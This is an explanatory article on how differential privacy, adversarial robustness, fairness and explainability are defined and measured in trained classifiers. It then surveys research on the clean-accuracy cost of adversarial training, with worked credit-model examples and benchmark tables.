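# Tradeoffs among privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability in trained models

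## What do the four properties mean, and how is each measured?

Privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability are four qualities people want from machine-learning models besides accuracy. Roughly, a private model reveals little about the individuals whose records it was trained on, a robust model still gives correct answers when someone tampers slightly with the input, a fair model does not serve some groups much worse than others, and an explainable model comes with an account of what drove each decision. Banks, insurers and hospitals use models to make or inform decisions about people, and regulators increasingly want all four qualities at once. But researchers have mostly studied them separately, using different training methods and tests, and a method that improves one quality often changes the others. Measuring these side effects requires a numerical definition of each quality.

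Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers, each with features $x$ (income, debts, years at the current address) and a label $y$, repaid or defaulted. Its credit model is a classifier, a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that turns $x$ into a score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of repayment. The lender approves applicants whose score passes a threshold. A loss function $L(\theta; x, y)$ measures the model's error on each record. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, so for a borrower who repaid, the loss is 0.11 if the score was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

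Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The gradient $g_i$ of the loss on record $i$ lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. At every step the training program picks a random batch of records, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. After training, the developer measures the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of unseen, unaltered test records it classifies correctly.

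### Privacy

Training records leave traces in a model's parameters. An outsider who could work out from the lender's model that Ana's record was in the training set would know that she had once borrowed there. If a hospital trained a model on patients in a medical study, the same inference could reveal a patient's illness.

Differential privacy (DP) puts a mathematical limit on such traces. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, applied to neural networks, a training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

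$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and any set $S$ of models that training might produce. The procedure has to involve chance, or the probabilities would be trivial. When $\delta = 0$, which researchers call pure DP, including or omitting Ana can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and smaller means stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ is an allowance for rare outcomes in which the limit fails; Abadi and colleagues advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and, as Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, points out, no later processing of the model can weaken it.

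The standard way to reach such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which changes the gradient step in two places. It clips each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$, and it adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\left[\sum_{i \in B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \sigma C\,\xi\right], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $B$ is the batch, $\lambda$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the noise level. With $C = 1$, clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged and shrinks one of length 10 tenfold, so no borrower can move the parameters by more than a fixed amount, and the noise then hides movements of that size. Each record's gradient must be clipped before averaging, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) identifies these per-record gradients as the slowest part of the method. Clipping also shrinks gradients most for records that the model fits badly, which is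 how DP-SGD can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and a procedure called an accountant adds up the total. For the same training run (10,000 steps, 1% of the records in each batch, $\sigma = 4$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$), the best earlier method gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$, while the accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced gave $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$. A reported $\varepsilon$ is therefore a proven upper limit on leakage, and the true leakage may be smaller.

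What does a given $\varepsilon$ mean for Ana? Suppose an attacker thinks it 50% likely that her record was in the training data, then examines the model. Under pure DP, the model that the attacker sees is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable if her record was in as if it was out. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, and the attacker's confidence can reach at most

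$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, proved that for any starting probability $\pi$ the limit is $1/(1 + e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\pi)/\pi)$. The first two result columns below follow from that formula. The last column gives the best accuracy an attacker could reach when guessing whether a record was in the training data, at even odds, against a procedure protected by Gaussian noise with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Its values follow from conversions that Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) tabulated in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*.

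| $\varepsilon$ | Pure DP: highest confidence from a 50% start | Pure DP: highest confidence from a 1% start | Gaussian noise: best accuracy at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 68% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 80% |

As a pure-DP guarantee, $\varepsilon = 8$ is nearly worthless, as the 99.97% figure suggests. But DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, and each run satisfies many $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs at once, so a single pair is a poor summary of its privacy. For an image classifier at $\varepsilon = 8$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Gomez and colleagues calculated that an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members can correctly identify at most 61% of members. The bound from the pair $(8, 10^{-5})$ alone is 99.95%.

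A nonzero $\delta$ also removes the cap on an attacker's confidence. Thudi and colleagues constructed a one-parameter model, trained for one noisy step at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, against which an attacker can be almost certain of membership, far above the 73% cap under pure DP at the same $\varepsilon$. The attacker makes an accusation only when the final parameter lands extremely far to one side, which almost never happens, and so identifies almost nobody.

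Two values of $\varepsilon$ can be compared only at the same $\delta$. A Gaussian procedure with $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ is less private than one with $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$. Gomez and colleagues propose replacing the pair with one number, $\mu$. Attacking a model with a given $\mu$ is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$. The image classifier above has $\mu = 1.57$. Papers still almost always report $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, according to Kulynych and Honkela (2026) in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych describes an informal convention by which machine-learning researchers generally accept an $\varepsilon$ below 10.

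Most models come with no $\varepsilon$, so researchers measure their privacy by attacking them. In membership inference, an attacker with access to the model is given a record and guesses whether it was in the training data. The simplest attack guesses that records with unusually low loss were, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran this attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It was right 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where membership should be most likely.

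Carlini and colleagues concluded that average accuracy is the wrong way to measure these attacks. An attack that exposes 0.1% of borrowers with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each borrower, but only the first harms anyone. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack correctly identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it wrongly labels as members), such as 0.1%. Their own attack, LiRA, trains many "shadow" models, some with Ana's record and some without. It fits a bell curve to the losses on her record in each group, then checks which curve better matches the real model's loss on that record. At low false-positive rates, it identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

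### Robustness

Robustness broadly means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Experiments on tradeoffs mostly use a narrower sense, in which an opponent alters the input on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with faint, calculated noise, or a loan application in which a risky applicant has changed several entries by a percent or two until the score crosses the approval threshold.

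"Slightly" needs a limit. For pictures the usual limit is on the largest change to any one pixel, for instance 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value in an ordinary image file. Papers often write this limit as $\varepsilon$ too, although it has nothing to do with the privacy budget; the letter $r$ avoids the clash. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the limit into the goal of training:

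$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|u\| \le r} L(\theta;\, x + u,\, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change $u$ that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the developer looks for parameters that keep even that worst-case loss low. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch, it searches for the worst change by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the result back inside the limit if it has gone outside. It then takes an ordinary training step on the altered inputs. This makes models harder to fool but typically lowers clean accuracy.

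The score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got 46% against their strongest attacks. Nobody can compute exact robust accuracy for a large network by trying every change, so published figures always measure accuracy against specific attacks. For years, authors chose which attacks to use.

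*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced that choice with a fixed suite of attacks, AutoAttack. It contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision; and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

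### What a failed attack leaves open

Rounding error is one cause of those inflated figures. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, but when a network is extremely confident, the probability of its chosen class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein divided such a network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions. The gradients came back and the measured robustness fell, even though the network was no easier to fool than before.

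Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find changes that the tested one missed. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but do not claim that it finds every successful change. Only a proof can give certainty, and methods that prove robustness exist, but when Croce and Hein wrote, they lagged well behind adversarial training for large changes to CIFAR-10 images.

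The same holds for privacy. A failed membership attack shows only that this attack fails, and Carlini and colleagues warned that training methods that seemed private against older attacks might not withstand theirs. The result also depends on how the tester sets up the attack. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA on models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting (fitting the training records more closely than new ones). They also removed two advantages that earlier tests had given the attacker: a decision threshold tuned on the target model's own data, and an even split between members and outsiders. When members made up 10% of the candidates or fewer, many more of the records LiRA identified as members were outsiders, and the records it flagged as most exposed changed from one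 training run to the next. So older experiments may overstate how much a carefully trained model leaks. But these results still cover only one attack, and only a DP guarantee covers attacks not yet invented.

DP can also be stricter than resistance to membership inference requires. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) describes an algorithm that does not satisfy DP for any finite $\varepsilon$, yet an attacker who does not already know the other records is right at most two-thirds of the time about whether any one person's record is in the dataset.

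### Fairness

Fairness measures need no attacker. The developer splits the test records into groups, by sex or age band for example, and compares results. The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the difference between the best-served and the worst-served group:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \max_{a,b}\,[\text{acc}(a) - \text{acc}(b)]$$

If the credit model is right for 92% of older applicants and 85% of younger ones, the gap is 7 points. For image classifiers, researchers often compare classes such as cats and trucks instead of groups of people. The measure is noisy for small groups because one error among 50 test records changes a group's accuracy by two points.

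A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. Suppose the model is right for 90% of both young and old applicants, but all its errors among the young are refusals of people who would have repaid, and all its errors among the old are loans to people who default. Equalized odds rules this out by requiring the same approval rate in every group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Demographic parity ignores the true outcomes and requires only that the model approve the same share of each group. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that these measures can conflict. For example, if 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a perfect predictor would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity. To interpret a claim that some protection "harms fairness", readers therefore need to know which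 measure got worse.

### Explainability

Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a lender can read them from top to bottom. For a neural network, the lender has to generate an explanation afterwards. An explanation here means information that the lender releases with a decision to show what drove it.

One common kind of explanation scores the features. A gradient explanation computes how fast the applicant's score would change as each feature changes; PGD uses nearly the same calculation to find its attacks. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses the model's scores rather than its gradients. It generates many variations of Ana's application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The formula's few coefficients are the explanation.

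SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players. Let $v(K)$ be the score one would expect knowing only the features in the set $K$. With $n$ features in all, the contribution of feature $i$ is its average effect over every order in which one could reveal the features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \not\ni i} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big]$$

Suppose the average score is 0.50, knowing only Ana's income makes it 0.70, knowing only her debts makes it 0.40, and knowing both makes it 0.55. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.175. Calculated the same way, her debts contribute −0.125. The two contributions add up to 0.05, the difference between Ana's score and the average score.

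A counterfactual explanation is the version of an application closest to the original that would have received a different decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been 2,000 euros lower. Formally, it is the $x'$ that minimizes the distance $d(x, x')$ subject to a different decision at $x'$. The search for an adversarial example is very similar but has a different purpose. An applicant can act on a counterfactual explanation, but someone probing the model can also use it to learn where the decision boundary lies.

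Explanations are judged by their fidelity, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model computes. For LIME, one can measure fidelity by generating new variations of Ana's application and checking how far the linear formula's scores are from the model's. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing combinations of protections, uses an explanation error of this general kind. A plausible explanation may still have low fidelity. As Cresswell notes, an explanation can fail to show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, and a reader may find it sensible because of that omission.

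Whatever the lender releases about its decisions also helps anyone trying to copy its model. In model extraction, an attacker submits many real or invented applications, collects the answers, and trains a new model to reproduce them. Success is measured by how often the copy and the original agree on new inputs. Extraction steals the lender's work, and it can also help the attacker prepare other attacks, because the copy can be queried without limit.

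### Measuring a tradeoff

To measure how a protection affects the other properties, a researcher trains the same model on the same data with and without it, then scores both versions on those properties. The lender might train its credit model once with ordinary gradient descent and once with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 2$, then compare clean accuracy, accuracy gap, robust accuracy and fidelity. If a difference exceeds the variation between two ordinary runs with different random starting points, the researcher can attribute it to the protection. The baseline matters even more when a developer combines several protections. Sharma and colleagues first run each one alone to check that a bad combined result doesn't come from a method that was already unstable. If a membership attack gives the same result before and after adversarial training, the training may not have harmed privacy, or the attack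 may have been too weak to detect the harm.

Binkyte and colleagues see one pattern behind all these comparisons. Each property requires the model's behaviour to stay the same under some change: swapping one training record, shifting the conditions of use, altering a protected attribute such as sex, or varying details that should be irrelevant. When these requirements conflict with each other, or with using the signals that make the model accurate, the model must give up some of a property or some accuracy. This gives the lender a reason to expect conflicts, but not a way to tell how large they are in its own model.

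A single before-and-after comparison also does not show that a conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the lender's plain model has 90% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 84% and 55%, and a method that needs less compute gives 82% and 50%. The adversarially trained model beats the third model on both measures, so neither measure gives a reason to choose the third. Choosing between the first two means giving up some clean accuracy or some robust accuracy. Those two models form the Pareto front, the set of options for which no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another.

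The front contains only the models people have tried so far. If someone gathers more data and trains a model with 88% clean and 57% robust accuracy, the 84% model drops off the front. Most of the clean accuracy that seemed to be lost to robustness was then lost because of one method on one dataset. Only a proof can establish a limit that no later method will cross, and only for the kind of data the proof assumes.

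## How much accuracy does adversarial robustness cost?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and 0% robust accuracy (on images adversarially changed by at most 0.031 per pixel). Adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%, so it lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. The best models now lose less than that, but researchers disagree about whether the loss could ever reach zero. The argument that it can't starts from a small synthetic dataset.

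### A dataset where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give each example a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

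The strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a small mean of size $\eta$ that has the same sign as the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at the same distance from zero, which is now three standard deviations. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

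Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $r = 2\eta = 0.06$. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, but it is enough to move the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly like those of an example with the opposite label, so their average gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

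Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this. Let $\delta$ be the share of clean inputs that a classifier gets wrong (it has nothing to do with the $\delta$ of differential privacy). If clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$ and $r \ge 2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To see where the bound comes from, suppose $p = 0.95$ and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and only the weak ones can correct it. The classifier errs on 1% of all inputs, so it can err on at most a fifth of these. It therefore follows the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. An attacker can always create that disagreement by reversing the weak features. In the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right, the classifier is then right at most a fifth of the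 time, which is 19% of all inputs. In the other 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label.

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. On this data, raising clean accuracy from 96% to 100% lowers the limit on robust accuracy from 76% to zero. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

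The mechanism in the invented example also occurs in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on it and found that the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none. Ordinary training on just the well-correlated pixels produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These experiments don't show whether real data also lacks any feature that is right nearly all the time, as the proof assumes. The loss of accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and it lowered clean accuracy only with more examples.

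### Choosing a point on the tradeoff

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of an attacked model into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share it gets right but that lie within $r$ of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The lender's plain model from the earlier example (90% clean and 30% robust accuracy) has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 60%. The adversarially trained model (84% and 55%) has a natural error of 16% and a boundary error of 29%, so the training removed 31 points of boundary error and added 6 points of natural error.

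Reducing natural error can greatly increase boundary error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into intervals of width $r$ with alternating labels. A classifier that matches the labels has no natural error, but every point is close enough to an edge for an attacker to change its prediction, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

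Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|u\| \le r} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+u)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how far the worst permitted change $u$ moves the model's output from its output on the original input. The second term doesn't use the label, so unlabelled images can help train the model. The developer sets the weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$. Standard adversarial training has no such weight because it applies a single loss to the altered input.

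On CIFAR-10, with a small network and a 20-step PGD attack, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. That is about four points of robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0, or roughly one point gained for each point lost. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because MNIST is the easier task.

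### The gap across 186 models

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what the same network would score after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores robust models with AutoAttack. The models classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Most are tested under the usual limit on how much an attack can change each pixel, but 20 of the CIFAR-10 models are tested under a limit on the total size of the change, which makes the attack weaker.

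Bunzel compared each model with several ordinary ones. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary network of the same design, because it removes the advantage of newer or larger designs. Bunzel found an exact match in published results for 90 models, used a related design for another 94, and had no match for two. All gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

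| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched design | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
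| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.2 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scores 95.3%. But that is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. WideResNet-28-10, an ordinary network of comparable design, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 14 points across the ten exact matches is a safer guide, though the sample is small.

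Averages over years of models also overstate the current loss of clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model of any design, but only about two points below that of ordinary networks from its own family, which score 95% to 96%. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024. The larger remaining weakness on CIFAR-10 is that even the most robust model misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

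These comparisons have limits. RobustBench contains nothing newer than 2024. The ordinary accuracies come from papers that used different training recipes, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the per-pixel group trained on extra data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had. If they didn't, the accuracy loss from robustness would look smaller than it is. The figures also average over all classes, and some classes lose more accuracy than others.

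### Could the cost be zero?

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues relies on a dataset whose classes overlap, so that a small change can turn a typical example of one label into a typical example of the other. Yang and colleagues measured whether real images overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 at some pixel, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. Across the four datasets they tested, this minimum distance was three to seven times the limit or more, after they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

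From this they proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The classifier picks the class containing the possible example closest to the input. If different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, an image that an attack has moved at most $r$ from its own class is still at least $r$ from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification.

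Building this classifier requires knowing every possible image of every class, so its existence doesn't show that a developer could train one. The paper's own adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but 43.5% on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the tradeoff somewhat. With TRADES at $\beta = 6$, it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.7%, still far below the ordinary network's 93.8%.

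*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers one possible explanation for why robust classifiers generalize so badly. It proves that a robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible to learn. In its construction, each input has many large features, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One extra, tiny feature reveals the label. An ordinary learner uses the tiny feature and gets everything right. If an attacker sets that feature to zero, the learner has to know the arbitrary function, which it can only learn by memorizing the label of each combination. With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large features, which allow 65,536 combinations. The training data covers at most 1.5% of them, and the learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51% whatever algorithm it uses.

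With enough data, the tradeoff disappears entirely on Prach and Lampert's dataset, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of features. No amount of data helps on the dataset that Tsipras and colleagues used.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation, which is too faint for people to make much use of and would not survive an attack. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained, so networks do use faint signals that a robust model must give up. Prach and Lampert also found that doubling the training data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, which is accuracy that a proof guarantees against any change within a limit (here, a small limit on total change). More computation on the same data helped much less.

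Another argument that the cost is avoidable is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues were less convinced, noting that models beat people on some benchmarks and suggesting that the models may do so by using the brittle features that people ignore.

### How far data and computing power go

Researchers generate extra CIFAR-10 training images with image models because collecting hundreds of millions of real ones is impractical. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying realism, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, data size and data quality. According to the formulas, earlier networks had been too large for their training data. Bartoldson and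 colleagues used the formulas to train a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder with the same amount of computation, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy.

Standard and robust accuracy rose together, which is the best evidence that much of the measured drop in standard accuracy came from too little data. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks, but it suggests that improving methods will matter more than scaling up training.

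The predicted plateau seems to be near 90% rather than 100% because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Many no longer showed the original object or clearly showed a different one, and they judged 727 invalid for this reason. If people correctly classified every image that the network did, average human accuracy under this attack would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. With the invalid images removed, the network scores 79.5% and people 96.5%. The human raters were three of the paper's own authors (GPT-4 also took part), so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but it is hard to dispute that some of the altered images shown in the paper are invalid.

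This also shows a gap in the separation argument. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets, but an attacker can make new ones. A change of 0.031 per pixel never turns one CIFAR-10 photograph into another with a different label, but it can turn a photograph of a horse into an image that people would call another animal.

### Changing the definition, or combining models

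If the true answer can change within the attack limit, a model that keeps its answer fixed there will sometimes be wrong. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the tradeoff to this. Under the usual definition of robust error, even a model that gave the true probability of every label for every input would not be optimal. They propose a slightly different measure, SCORE, which compares the model's output on an altered input with the true probabilities for that altered input, not with the label of the original. Under SCORE, the model that gives the true probabilities is both the most accurate and the most robust, so the tradeoff disappears by definition.

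Whether that solves the problem depends on who alters the input. SCORE seems right for the horse that now looks like another animal. On the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, though, it would count the opposite label as correct after an attack, because the altered features look like that label's. A lender could not accept this, because an applicant who slightly changes a few thousand entries until the file resembles a good borrower's is as likely to default as before.

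A more practical response is to keep the usual definition and improve the balance after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter before each activation function (the step that determines how strongly a unit responds) in a network that has already had adversarial training. The filter replaces values close to their usual average with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. This produced the CIFAR-10 model with 75.3% robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, after a transformation that adjusts the robust network's confidence and barely affects its accuracy. Neither network needs retraining.

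| Dataset | *MeanSparse*, clean / robust | *MixedNUTS*, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% / 75.3% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% / 44.8% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% / 62.1% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

Both are on the Pareto front. The hybrid's tradeoff looks favorable on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is eight points higher and its robustness three points lower. But it runs two networks on each image, with about 500 million parameters in total on CIFAR-10, compared with 79 million for the efficient network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

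### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to get more out of adversarial training at a fixed size. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much attacks changed a small CIFAR-10 network's raw outputs. They expected the largest changes on images where the attack succeeded, but found smaller changes there than on images where it failed. The network already responded consistently to the images where the attack succeeded, but its decision boundary lay too close to them. Their method therefore trains the output to change in proportion to the size of the alteration, and it improved on 12 recent methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes another modification of adversarial training, which had the best average of clean and robust accuracy among ten methods on CIFAR-100. Both gains are for modest networks, where a typical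 competitor gets 52% clean and 24% robust accuracy, and they do not show what would happen at the scale of the leading models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

Scale may also help less against other kinds of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images against visible alterations such as overlaid geometric patterns. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in network size with a 13.4-point drop. The larger networks were usually trained on more data, so the two effects are partly mixed together.

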